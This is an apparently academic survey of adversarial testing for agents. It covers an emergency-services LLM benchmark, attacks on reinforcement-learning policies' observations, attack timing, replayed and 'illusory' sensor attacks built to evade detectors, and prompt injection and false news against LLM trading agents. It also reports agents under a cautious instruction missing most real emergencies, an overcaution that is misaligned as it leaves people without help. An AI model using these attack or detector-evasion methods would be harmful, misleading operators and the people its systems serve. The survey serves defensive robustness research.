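*SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) defines families of adversarial scenarios for language-model agents in emergency services. The agents can use simulated tools to send public alerts, dispatch responders, look up citizens' records, update a log, search past incidents or pass a case to a human. The attacker can put text into calls and reports, impersonate an authority, steer a conversation over several turns or falsify one tool's result, but cannot access the model's weights.

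The 190 scenarios form six families, two of them with no attacker:

- **A:** 40 genuine, urgent emergencies, in which the agent must act.
- **B:** 38 ambiguous reports, in which it must not overreact.
- **C:** 38 attempts to make it ignore a real emergency.
- **D:** 30 attempts to trigger an unwarranted alert.
- **E:** 24 attempts to obtain more personal records than the task needs.
- **F:** 20 attacks through a falsified tool result.

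Families C, D and E differ from one another in the attacker's aim, while F differs from them in where the attacker's text enters. The legitimate content comes from real emergency calls and disaster messages. The attack texts combine material from public collections with instructions written for the benchmark.

The benign families are there because refusing to act is not a safe default in this job. An agent that never dispatches anyone would resist every attempt to trigger a false alert. Yusuf and colleagues therefore score two errors separately. Under-reaction means that the agent neither took the right kind of action nor passed the case to a human where that was enough. Over-reaction means that it took a forbidden action. The mean harm over N scenarios is

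H = (1/N) · Σ (cost of a miss · u + cost of a false action · o),

where u is 1 if the agent under-reacted in that scenario and o is 1 if it over-reacted, and otherwise they are 0. A program calculates both from the log of tool calls, so no language model has to judge the answers. The check for under-reaction looks only at the type of tool the agent used. Sending the wrong kind of unit still counts as a dispatch.

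Yusuf and colleagues compared having no defence with two defences. One was an instruction to escalate rather than act when in doubt. The other was their own "trust gate", which marks untrusted text, searches it for suspicious patterns and sends consequential actions to a human if it finds any. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 190 scenarios under each of the three conditions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 45 scenarios each, for a total of 840 episodes.

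| Model | Measure | No defence | Caution | Trust gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Attack success | 2.7% | 1.8% | 0% |
| | Urgent emergencies missed | 37.5% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| | Mean harm | 0.85 | 1.33 | 0.66 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Attack success | 3.7% | 0% | 3.7% |
| | Urgent emergencies missed | 44.4% | 100% | 44.4% |
| | Mean harm | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | Attack success | 0% | 0% | 0% |
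| | Urgent emergencies missed | 62.5% | 100% | 37.5% |
| | Mean harm | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.60 |

The attacks rarely worked, but the agents missed many real emergencies even when nobody attacked them. A benchmark without family A would have ranked the cautious instruction as equal to or better than no defence on all three models. Family A also showed that, with no attacker involved, Haiku missed 18% of emergencies in call transcripts but 83% of those in terse disaster reports. All seven successful attacks belonged to family C, in which the agent ignores a real emergency.

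The percentages for the two larger models are consistent with only eight or nine urgent emergencies per model (own calculation), so the trust gate's advantage on GPT-5 amounts to two scenarios. Under each defence, a content filter also blocked 11 to 15 of GPT-5's attack scenarios before they reached the model, and GPT-5's 0% attack success is based on as few as 12 episodes. The designers also decide when passing a case to a human is enough. The cautious instruction tells agents to pass cases to a human, so its poor score may depend partly on this choice.

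The agents never over-reacted, so the penalty for a false action did not affect any harm score. Each score equals nine times the number of under-reactions, divided by the number of scenarios (own calculation). SentryBench can measure a trade-off between over-reacting and under-reacting, but these scores reflect only under-reactions.

Yusuf and colleagues also fixed the attack texts in advance, and they list an adaptive attacker as future work. They wrote some attack instructions to match the trust gate's patterns and others to evade them, so the gate's measured benefit depends on the proportion of each. A real attacker could use more of the evasive instructions.

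### Five families for the heating controller

Suppose the boiler warms the room by 0.05 degrees per minute when on, and the room cools at the same rate when the boiler is off. With the same rule as before (on below 20 degrees, otherwise off) and no attacker, the temperature stays very close to 20. I calculated the following figures myself, ignoring the small deduction for burning gas.

In the **constant bias** family, the attacker adds the same error to every reading. The settings are the error's size, direction, start and duration. In the earlier example, readings half a degree too low all day reduce the return by 720. This family tests whether anything checks the thermometer against another source, such as a second thermometer.

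**Replayed hour.** The attacker records sixty true readings and plays them back later, choosing which hour to record, when to replay it and how often. For example, the recording might come from a cold morning when the boiler warmed the room from 17 to 20 degrees. If it is replayed when the room is already at 20, the boiler runs for an hour and heats the room to 23. The recorded temperature rises as it should with the boiler on, so the only visible flaws are two jumps of 3 degrees, one when the recording starts and one when the true readings resume. The attack works because the controller can't distinguish an old reading from a new one.

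In the **delay** family, every reading arrives late, and the main setting is the length of the delay. With a ten-minute delay, the controller turns the boiler off ten minutes after the room has passed 20 degrees and turns it on equally late, so the room swings between about 19.5 and 20.5 degrees. The largest error is the same as under the half-degree bias, but the average error is half as large, so the return falls by about 360. This family tests whether the controller treats an outdated reading as current.

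**Dropouts.** Some readings never arrive. The settings are the number of missing readings and how they are grouped. Suppose the controller repeats its last action when it has no reading, and 144 of the day's 1,440 readings are missing. If every tenth reading is missing, the room drifts by at most another 0.05 degrees or so. If all 144 are missing in a row just after the boiler has come on, the room ends up about 7 degrees too warm. The controller's behavior without data matters more than the number of missing readings.

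**One false reading at the switching moment** is a family in which the attacker waits until the temperature is just above 20 degrees, then reports a value just below it. Scenarios in this family differ in the minute of the false reading and the size of the error. This controller recovers at the next true reading. But if the boiler must run for at least 30 minutes once lit, to reduce wear, the same false reading warms the room by 1.5 degrees. The family tests for decisions that the agent cannot quickly reverse.

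A perturbation limit describes the constant bias and the single false reading fairly well. Delay and dropouts do not change the value of any reading, so even a limit of zero would permit them.

### The limit of any list

A list of families covers only the failures its designers thought of. Menzel and colleagues consider it impossible to write a complete set of requirements for highly automated vehicles, and an attacker makes the task harder by looking for whatever the list omits. Searching a family for its most harmful settings helps, but it can't find failures outside that family.

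A controller that tolerates a short delay and a few dropouts separately may still fail when both occur, but testing combinations requires many more tests. Five families with ten settings each take 50 tests separately, while testing every pair of settings from different families takes 1,000. Passing every test is therefore evidence only about the listed disturbances at the settings tested.

The main families for agents in streams are the following, with benign controls included because they expose agents that resist attacks by doing nothing.

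| Family | What changes | Typical settings | Weakness it probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to observations | Any observation, within a limit | Perturbation limit, attack budget | Sensitivity to small differences in input |
| Timed attacks | Observations at a few chosen steps | Number of steps, rule for choosing them | Moments when one wrong action is costly |
| Manipulated feeds | The content of a data or news source | Share of false items, size of the error, duration | Reliance on a single source |
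| Hostile instructions | Messages, web pages or tool results | Position, wording, attacker's aim | Treating content as a command |
| Noise and faults | Sensor values or actions, often at random | Size, frequency, duration | Dependence on clean signals |
| Delays and dropouts | When inputs arrive, or whether they do | Length of delay, number and grouping of gaps | Acting on old or missing data |
| Poisoning | Training data, rewards or stored memory | Share of altered entries, time until use | Learning from unverified data |
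| Altered dynamics | The effects of the agent's actions | Size and timing of the change | Reliance on familiar conditions |
| Hostile participants | The behaviour of another person, vehicle or agent | Permitted actions, knowledge of the agent | Unfamiliar behaviour by others |
| Benign controls | Nothing | Urgency, ambiguity, form of the input | Excessive caution or false alarms |

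## How does an attacker choose what to change and when?

An attacker who can alter an agent's observations has to decide at each step whether to interfere and what to show the agent. The earliest attacks on policies interfered at every step, so the attacker only had to choose what to show.

### A gradient step on every frame

Huang and colleagues attacked policies that play the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. At each step the policy receives the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. The attacker applies FGSM, the one-step gradient method, to this input, using the policy's top-rated action as the label.

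Some of the policies were deep Q-networks (DQNs). A DQN estimates Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays well afterwards, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A tiny change to one pixel almost never changes which action that is, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to choose a change. To avoid this problem, Huang and colleagues converted the Q-values into probabilities, but only to compute the attack.

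With ε = 0.001, the agent's score fell by half or more in many cases. An 8-bit image file stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so saving the frame as an 8-bit image again would erase a change this small. The attacker therefore needs direct access to the network's input values. Larger changes don't have this limitation. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues attacked ordinary DQNs with an ε of one 8-bit step and ten gradient steps per frame. The average score fell from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 34 to 0 in Freeway, the lowest possible scores in both games.

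Huang and colleagues also let the attacker change a few pixels a lot, which did more damage than changing every pixel slightly with the same total change across the input. At ε = 0.001, this total is enough to turn about 28 pixels from black to white (own calculation). In one Pong example, the attacker's best few-pixel change was to add a fake ball below the real one.

Attacks also transferred between policies. In most games, a change computed on a policy trained from a different random start or by a different algorithm still lowered the target policy's scores considerably, though less than a change computed on the target policy itself.

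### Attacks guided by value estimates

FGSM makes the best action less likely but doesn't control which action replaces it. In 2018, Pattanaik and colleagues proposed steering the agent towards the action with the lowest value. The attacker searches within the perturbation limit for the observation o that minimises Q(s, π(o)), where π(o) is the action the policy takes on o. The formula uses the true state s because the attack doesn't change it. Zhang and colleagues found that the original method had used the altered observation in place of s as well, and that correcting this made the attack work better.

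The attack's strength depends on how accurate the Q-function is, and many agents don't have one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method, learns only V(s), the value of being in a state. Showing the agent the observation with the lowest V is a poor substitute, because the agent may still act correctly. Suppose a room is at 17 degrees, the target is 20, and the attacker reports 15. The estimated value falls because 15 is further from the target, but the controller turns on the boiler, which is also the right action at 17 degrees.

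Zhang and colleagues proposed two attacks that avoid this problem. In the Robust Sarsa attack, the attacker watches the agent and learns a separate Q-function for the agent's policy. A penalty during learning keeps the estimates from jumping when the action changes slightly, since such jumps would send the attacker in the wrong direction. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack looks for the observation that changes the policy's action probabilities the most, without using any values. It is the action-changing attack from the earlier comparison on the robot Ant.

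They tested the attacks on PPO policies for three other simulated robots, with these average returns over 50 episodes:

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Lowest-V observation | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

Walker2d looks robust under every attack except Robust Sarsa, which cuts its return by four fifths. The lowest-V attack does not measurably harm Walker2d or Humanoid.

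### Why the largest change is not always the most harmful

Suppose an agent at a junction can either leave with a reward of 4 or continue to a second junction, where one exit gives a reward of 10 and the other gives nothing. A good agent continues and collects 10. Now suppose an attacker can make the agent take the wrong action at either junction.

An attacker who always blocks the best action makes the agent leave at the first junction with a reward of 4. The attacker would do better to let the agent continue and interfere only at the second junction, which leaves the agent with no reward. An attacker who steers the agent to the action with the lowest Q-value makes the same mistake. Leaving has a Q-value of 4 and continuing has one of 10, so this attacker also makes the agent leave. These Q-values don't account for any later interference by the attacker.

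*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses small environments like this one to prove that both rules can miss the strongest attack. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives an example on a grid where the routes to the reward and the penalty pass through the same square. The best action in that square also leads towards the penalty, so an attacker who changes that action protects the agent from the worst outcome.

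Qiaoben and colleagues therefore first train a separate "deceptive" policy that seeks the lowest possible return in the environment, and then alter the observations so that the agent imitates it. This works only if the attacker can induce the deceptive policy's actions within the perturbation limit.

### Attackers that learn, and PA-AD

An attacker can also learn by trial and error which changes do harm over a whole episode. Zhang and colleagues trained such an attacker in 2021. It had to produce the entire altered observation, which is 111 numbers for Ant but 28,224 for an Atari input of the size Huang and colleagues used. Trial and error works poorly with so many numbers to set.

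Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD), a method from Sun and colleagues, splits the task between two programs. The director learns which action to make the agent take, and the actor works out how to alter the observation to cause that action. Against an agent that always takes its top-rated action, each step goes as follows.

1. The director receives the true state and names a target action.
2. The actor looks for an observation within the perturbation limit that makes the policy prefer the target action by the widest margin. Sun and colleagues use a single FGSM step for this.
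3. The agent acts on the altered observation, and the environment moves to the next state and gives a reward.
4. The director records the state, the target, the reward with its sign reversed, and the next state. It uses these records to improve its choices.

In Atari the director chooses among at most 18 actions, however many pixels the screen has. The pixel changes are computed using the gradient, so the director can use trial and error to learn where actions lead. At the junction, it could learn to choose "continue" first and the worthless exit second.

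When an agent samples its actions from a distribution, the director instead chooses a direction, such as "more probability on left, less on right", and the actor shifts the probabilities as far that way as the limit allows. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one strongest attack always lies at the edge of what the limit allows, so the director doesn't have to learn how hard to push.

They also prove that a perfect director and a perfect actor together make the strongest possible attacker. Neither is perfect in practice, because the actor's single gradient step only approximates the best change and the director may stop learning too early.

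The table shows average scores of DQN agents over 1,000 episodes. All attacks on the same game used the same perturbation limit, which never exceeded 0.0005.

| Game | No attack | Block the best action | Aim for the lowest Q | MAD | 2021 learned attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −10 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 34 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
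| Seaquest | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

The attacker from 2021 learned almost nothing in the same number of training steps. Among the simpler rules, blocking the best action works better in Pong and aiming for the lowest Q works better in RoadRunner, so a tester who runs only one of them can badly overestimate an agent's robustness. PA-AD's lead is sometimes small, as in Seaquest, where a refined version of the attack that blocks the best action reached 2,337.

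On Ant, PA-AD reduced the return to −2,580, compared with −872 for the 2021 attacker. On HalfCheetah, however, the 2021 attacker reduced the return further (to −660, compared with −356 for PA-AD), which contradicts the abstract's claim that PA-AD "universally outperforms" earlier attacks. Unlike the 2021 attacker, PA-AD also needs the policy's weights, which it uses to compute gradients.

Agents trained for robustness can also withstand one attack and fail under a stronger one. The Ant policy trained this way scored 4,662 under the MAD attack but −1,296 under PA-AD with the same limit. All these policies were small networks trained for one game or one robot, so the scores are better evidence of how attacks compare than of how fragile larger agents are today.

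The strongest attack isn't always the most useful test, because testers can't rank agents that all score −21. They can avoid this by running the same attack at several perturbation limits. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a similar concern about training, where attacks that are too strong can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from.

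Some newer attacks assume much less access. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker starts with only recordings of safe runs, which may come from a different controller. It uses them to build a substitute policy and a model of the safety constraints, and searches for a new change at every control step. The attacker in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects its own data by disturbing the agent with random or gradient-based changes and recording the resulting actions and rewards. It then uses this data to tune its strategy.

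### One disturbance for every step

All these attacks compute a new change for each observation, which takes time. A game that draws 60 frames a second leaves about 17 milliseconds per frame. An attacker who can't keep up can prepare one disturbance δ in advance and add it to every observation. It first records N observations x₁, …, x_N and the actions a₁, …, a_N that the policy took on them, and then solves

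maximise (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(π(xᵢ + δ), aᵢ) over δ, subject to no entry of δ exceeding ε in size.

This is the formula for a single image with an average over many inputs. During the episode, the attacker only has to do an addition and doesn't need to read the observation.

For a linear policy, the shortcut loses no effectiveness if the attacker only needs to push the answer in one direction. In the earlier example of a classifier with four inputs, the change that turned A into B lowers the weighted sum by 0.4 whatever the input is. But if the classifier would have answered B anyway, the same change only moves it further from an error. To cause errors in both directions, the attacker also needs the opposite pattern and must know which answer the classifier is about to give.

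In a deep network the gradient varies from one input to the next, so a fixed disturbance is usually weaker than one computed for each input. It is also easier to find, because a defender can recover the pattern by averaging many altered frames and subtracting an average of clean ones. The thermometer that reads half a degree low all day is the simplest example of a fixed disturbance, since the attacker chooses one offset and adds it to all 1,440 readings.

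### Choosing the moments

In Pong, a wrong move matters little while the ball is far from the paddle. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) examines how few frames an attacker needs to alter, partly because altering every frame makes the attacker easier to detect.

For an episode of L steps and an attack budget k, let bₜ be 1 if the attacker interferes at step t and 0 if it doesn't. The agent observes sₜ + bₜδₜ, where sₜ is the true observation and δₜ is the change. The attacker's problem is to

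minimise the expected return over all bₜ and δₜ, subject to b₁ + … + b_L ≤ k.

An attacker cannot feasibly try every schedule. There are about 2.4 × 10²³ ways to choose exactly 25 of 100 steps to alter (own calculation), and each alteration also changes the observations that follow.

Lin and colleagues replace the search with a simple rule based on how strongly the agent prefers one action over another. The preference gap is

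c(s) = (probability of the most likely action) − (probability of the least likely action),

and the attacker interferes whenever c(s) is at or above a threshold. If a Pong agent gives up, stay and down probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the gap is 0.03 and the attacker waits. When the ball is close and the probabilities are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, the gap is 0.94 and the attacker acts. It then uses an iterative gradient method to make the least likely action the agent's first choice. For a DQN, the attacker converts the Q-values into probabilities first.

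Across five Atari games, attackers who followed this rule altered an average of 25% of frames and did as much damage as attackers who altered every frame. Lin and colleagues found that figure by running the attack with many thresholds and taking the lowest rate that matched the full attack, which an attacker with only one episode couldn't do. The threshold also can't hold the attack to a fixed number of frames, because nobody knows in advance how many will pass it. Lin and colleagues limited the attack partly to avoid detection, but they didn't test it against a detector.

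*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* used the agent's value estimate to choose which frames to alter in Pong. About 120 alterations per episode chosen this way did much more damage than about 125 made every ten frames. Since the counts were nearly equal, the difference comes from the timing.

The preference gap has two weaknesses. For a DQN, it depends on the scale of the rewards. Q-values of 10 and 5 give a gap of 0.99, while 0.10 and 0.05 give a gap of 0.025, although the better action's value is double the other's in both cases (own calculation). The gap also reflects only the agent's current preference. An agent that is certain of its choice at both junctions has a gap of 1 at both, so an attacker who can make only one alteration would make it at the first and leave the agent with 4.

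### Steering the agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues designed the "enchanting attack" for an attacker who wants a particular outcome, such as a car hitting a certain obstacle. The attacker trains a model on game video to predict future frames from the current frame and a sequence of actions. At each step, the attacker then does the following:

1. It samples 2,000 sequences of actions and uses the model to predict where each would lead.
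2. It keeps the 400 whose final frames are closest to the target, samples new sequences similar to them, and repeats this for a few rounds.
3. It takes the best sequence found and alters the current observation so that the agent takes the first action in it.
4. When the next frame arrives, it makes a new plan, in case the agent didn't do as intended.

In three of the five games, the attack brought the agent close to the target in more than 70% of attempts when the target was less than 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video model predicts less accurately.

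The targets were less demanding than an obstacle on a road. Lin and colleagues created each one by letting the agent act at random for a number of steps from a saved position and recording where it ended up. After only a few steps, an unattacked agent may end up in nearly the same place. The success rates aren't compared with how often an unattacked agent would reach the targets, so they don't show how often the attack was the cause, especially for nearby targets.

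The planning also takes a lot of computation. If the model predicts one frame at a time, looking 40 steps ahead with 2,000 sequences requires 80,000 frame predictions per round. The attacker can pause a simulator during this computation, but not a car on the road.

### When each chance comes only once

An attacker in a real stream can't replay the episode to try another threshold. Mladenovic and colleagues study the case where n items arrive one after another and the attacker may alter at most k of them. An item's value is the loss that attacking it would cause. The attacker learns this value when the item arrives and must attack it immediately or not at all.

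This is the k-secretary problem from the theory of optimal stopping. An employer interviews n candidates in random order, must accept or reject each one on the spot, and wants the k hires with the highest total value. Algorithms for hiring therefore also work for timing attacks. They are usually judged by their competitive ratio, which is the expected total divided by the best total possible in hindsight. For k = 1, the best strategy in a long stream is to let about 37% of the items pass and then take the first one that is better than all of those. Its ratio is 1/e, or about 0.37.

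VIRTUAL+, the algorithm that Mladenovic and colleagues propose, works in a similar way for larger budgets. The attacker observes the first t items without acting and keeps a reference list of the k highest values. After that, whenever an item's value is at least as high as the lowest on the list, the attacker takes it if it has attacks left, and the new value replaces the lowest one. (The printed algorithm would allow one attack too many, while the proof uses the correct limit.)

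The older VIRTUAL algorithm has a more cautious rule. It takes an item only if the value that the item pushes off the list dates from the observation period. Otherwise it updates the list and skips the item.

For example, suppose an attacker has a budget of two attacks on a stream with the values 4, 9, 2, 6, 7, 10, 3, 8, 5, 1, and observes the first three items before attacking. After 4, 9 and 2, the reference list is 9 and 4.

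| Next value | List before | VIRTUAL+ | VIRTUAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9, 4 | Takes it | Takes it, because the 4 dates from the observation period |
| 7 | 9, 6 | Takes it and has no attacks left | Lets it go, because the 6 arrived later |
| 10 | 9, 7 | Can't take it | Lets it go, because the 7 arrived later |

VIRTUAL's list is now 10 and 9, and none of the remaining values reaches 9. VIRTUAL+ ends with 6 and 7, which total 13, and VIRTUAL ends with only 6. With hindsight, the attacker would have taken 10 and 9, which total 19. It missed the 9 because it was still observing when that value arrived, and it missed the 10 because it had already used up its budget.

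The guarantees are averages over all possible orders of the stream. VIRTUAL guarantees a ratio of 1/e. In long streams, VIRTUAL+ has a ratio of at least 0.427 for a budget of k = 2, 0.457 for k = 3 and 0.4769 for k = 4. These are the best ratios proved for any algorithm with a single observation period.

For k = 2 the argument is short. One of the two most valuable items in the whole stream always beats the lower value on the list. If it arrives after the observation period, the attacker takes it unless both attacks are gone. Let α be the share of the stream that the attacker only observes, and let x be the share that has passed when the item arrives. The attacker still has both attacks if the two best items so far came during the observation period, which has probability (α/x)². It has used exactly one with probability 2(α/x)² · ln(x/α). Adding the two and integrating over x from α to 1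 gives

ratio = α · [3(1 − α) + 2α · ln α],

which is largest, at 0.427, when the attacker observes about 38% of the stream.

An attacker without access to the target model has to estimate each item's value with a substitute model. Suppose each item in the true top k also appears in the estimated top k with probability at least q. Mladenovic and colleagues prove that, if the estimates are independent, the competitive ratio is at least q times what it would be with exact values. With q = 0.5 and k = 2, the guarantee falls to about 0.21.

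They tested this on image classifiers, using random orderings of the test pictures. The attacker computed each altered picture on a substitute network and never queried the target. The table shows the percentage of submitted pictures that fooled the target, with a budget of 1,000. PGD (projected gradient descent) is normally the stronger attack. "Robust" networks were trained on altered pictures.

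| Target networks | FGSM, random picks | FGSM, VIRTUAL+ | PGD, random picks | PGD, VIRTUAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 45.7 | 82.9 | 67.9 | 49.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 59.2 | 85.2 | 68.6 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 65.0 | 95.8 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| MNIST, robust | 2.1 | 12.7 | 1.9 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 32.5 | 91.7 | 38.7 | 94.2 |

On the three sets of ordinary networks, PGD works better than FGSM when the attacker picks pictures at random, but worse when the attacker uses VIRTUAL+. PGD raises the loss on the substitute even for pictures that don't fool the target, so a high estimated loss is a poor basis for choosing which pictures to submit. On MNIST, choosing PGD pictures this way did worse than choosing them at random.

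The robust CIFAR-10 networks are much harder to fool than the ordinary ones when the attacker picks inputs at random, but easier to fool when the attacker chooses when to attack. Mladenovic and colleagues explain that some attacks with a very high estimated loss still fail on ordinary networks. Such failures nearly disappear on robust networks, so the attacker can more reliably choose attacks that will succeed. The effect doesn't appear on MNIST, where the robust networks resisted both kinds of attack well. On the robust CIFAR-10 networks, testing with random picks would show that FGSM succeeds about a third of the time, while an attacker who waits for good opportunities succeeds nine times out of ten.

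These targets are classifiers that receive pictures in random order. In an agent's episode, neighbouring observations resemble each other and dangerous moments come in clusters. An attack may also end the episode early, so the attacker doesn't know how long the stream will be. The value of an attack can also depend on later ones. At the junction, for example, letting the agent continue helps the attacker only if the attacker can interfere again.

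### Learned timing against a controller

*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) tests attack timing against controllers whose actions affect what comes next. The attacker tries to make the system crash but can jam the controller only for a limited time. The systems are a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart (CartPole) and a simulated quadrotor drone. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning chooses when to jam, and the paper compares it with one that jams continuously from the start.

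To crash 95% of episodes, the trained attacker needed 34 time steps of jamming on the pendulum and 35 on CartPole, while the simple one needed 30 on both. The trained attacker's average on the pendulum was 22.7 steps, but this can't be compared with the simple attacker's 30, which is a near-worst case. The trained attacker had learned to start immediately and jam in one block, so its timing gave it no advantage.

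On the quadrotor, timing did help. The trained attacker crashed every episode and needed 31 steps to reach the 95% mark, whereas jamming from the start needed more than 80. A greedy attacker, which also jammed immediately in one block, used 2.7 times as much jamming and crashed only 58% of episodes. The trained attacker typically waited a single step, by which time the drone was slightly closer to stable flight, so the paper concludes that the advantage didn't come from a better starting moment. Unlike the other two, the trained attacker often stopped jamming and started again, averaging 1.79 separate blocks per episode.

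## What happens when the feed itself is manipulated?

Most of the attacks on policies described so far kept each altered observation close to the true one, but an attacker who controls a whole data source doesn't have to. If a room is at 26 degrees and the thermometer feed reports 20, the reading is six degrees off but looks ordinary. A forged headline can be false in every detail and still have the length, tone and vocabulary of a real one. A perturbation limit is of little use for describing such attacks, and a search for odd-looking items will miss them.

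### Replayed sensor readings

Control engineers know this problem from industrial plants. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant. One version recorded normal sensor readings and played them back during the attack, so the plant's monitoring showed nothing wrong.

In the earlier example of a replayed hour, the readings jumped by 3 degrees when the recording started. If the heating controller has held the room near 20 degrees all morning, the attacker can avoid that jump by replaying an hour from the same morning. The controller switches the boiler on at the same points as in the recording, so the readings still seem to respond to the boiler. Meanwhile, the attacker can open the windows and let the room go cold.

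In *Secure Control against Replay Attacks*, Mo and Sinopoli (2009) analysed attacks that replay recorded sensor readings to a standard class of linear controllers. The alarm in these controllers compares each reading with the one predicted by a model of the plant. For many such systems, the alarm soon goes off no more often during a replay than in normal operation. Mo and Sinopoli propose adding small random changes to the controller's commands, because a recording can't contain the response to a random command issued after it was made.

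The heating controller could do this by switching the boiler off for single minutes at random. Each time, the true temperature would fall by 0.05 degrees instead of rising by 0.05, a difference of 0.1. If the thermometer's random error has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, one test is weak evidence. After 50 tests, however, the missing response would be about five times the standard error of its average (own calculation). The tests would make temperature control slightly worse.

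### Illusory attacks

Random commands expose recorded readings, but an attacker who sees the controller's commands and has a model of the room can simulate readings that respond to every command, including the random ones.

Franzmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory Attacks*, built a formal limit on the attacker around this idea. Let τ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …) be the observations and actions of one episode. Let P be the distribution of τ without an attacker and Q its distribution under attack. The attacker's problem is to

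minimise the expected return, subject to D(P, Q) ≤ ε,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily a statistician could tell the two distributions apart from samples. In the picture formula, ε limits the distance between an input and the truth. Here it limits how much the whole sequence differs from normal ones, and single observations may be as false as the attacker likes. If ε is 0, no test that uses only the observations and actions can do better than guessing.

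Suppose the room starts each day somewhere between 17 and 23 degrees, and today it starts at 17. The attacker simulates a room that starts at 20 and sends the controller the simulated readings. The controller runs the boiler half the time, which keeps the simulated room near 20. In the real room, this only balances the heat loss, so the temperature stays near 17 all day. The return is about −4,320, compared with about −90 without the attack (own calculation). To stay undetectable over many days, the attacker would have to draw each simulated starting temperature at random from the usual range, and on some days the attack would do little harm.

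Franzmeyer and colleagues found that automated detectors had much more trouble detecting illusory attacks than earlier attacks on observations. In a small study, people also found them harder to spot. Earlier attacks can keep every observation close to the truth and still produce a sequence that breaks the environment's rules, such as a pole swinging left after a push that should send it right. A detector therefore has to check whether each observation follows from the previous observation and action.

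Even that check fails when ε is 0, as it is for the forged history in the proof by Kaplowitz and colleagues. The defender then needs information that the attacker doesn't control, such as readings from a second thermometer on its own wire.

### False evidence and planted instructions

News is harder to check in this way because no physical law links one headline to the next. A headline that doesn't follow from earlier ones may be an attack, or it may report a real, unexpected event that the agent needs to know about. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes.

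Some investors now let language-model agents read the news and trade for them. An attacker can mislead such an agent by planting text in its feed. In prompt injection, the text contains instructions, such as telling the agent to ignore its trading rules. The text can also contain false claims about the world, which lead the agent to a bad decision even though it follows its rules.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) compares the two on 15 US stocks in about 10,000 decisions. The main agent makes one call to GPT-4o-mini, which receives prices, technical indicators, the agent's current position and the news, and outputs buy, sell or hold with a number of shares. The attacker knows nothing about the agent and can only post in public channels. An attack succeeds if the action or the number of shares differs from the agent's decision without the added text. In 150 control runs with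 no added text, the decision never changed, so random variation doesn't explain the results.

| Added text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A specific false event, such as an arrest | 79.1% |
| A fake panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several sources that appear to agree | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A claim that market sentiment has shifted | 50.7% |
| All false evidence | 61.7% |
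| All planted instructions | 13.8% |

Wang and Saxena's explanation is that planted instructions conflict with the agent's trading rules, while false news is the kind of input those rules tell it to act on.

The gap between 14% and 62% is large, but the categories are not entirely clean. A quarter of the planted instructions tried to misuse tools, which this agent doesn't have. Without them, the success rate of planted instructions is 16.2%. The rate also varied widely by stock, with planted instructions changing more than half of the decisions on two stocks and none on four others. The texts with one-sided evidence also contained an instruction, because they told the agent to decide on that evidence alone.

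False evidence also doesn't always work better than planted instructions. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a trading system of several GPT-4.1 agents. False articles moved 19% to 22% of decisions to the attacker's chosen action, and instructions hidden in social-media posts moved 24% to 30%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The attacker in this study replaced only a tenth of the articles and had to produce one particular action, whereas Wang and Saxena counted any change as a success. How much better false evidence works therefore depends on the agent, the wording and the definition of success.

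### Credibility cues and the decision the agent was about to make

Two of Wang and Saxena's false reports changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks in every repetition. One was about a chief executive's arrest, and the other was about a finance chief who resigned after admitting that revenue was inflated. Each is about 30 words long, and nobody had tuned either one to the agent.

The arrest report's success rate fell from 100% to 0% when Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the signs of urgency, although the claim stayed the same. Adding a phrase such as "unconfirmed reports suggest" reduced success by 60% to 80%. They tested each report in this experiment on a single stock, with five runs per wording, so the fall to 0% is evidence about one report on one stock. An agent may reasonably give less weight to a claim without a source, but an attacker can easily name one.

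Wang and Saxena added as many as 240 other headlines on three stocks alongside the false report, and the attack still worked every time. Those headlines were general market commentary, though, and none contradicted the report. Reports about a different company changed only 7% of decisions. The agent apparently checked which company a report was about but not whether it was true.

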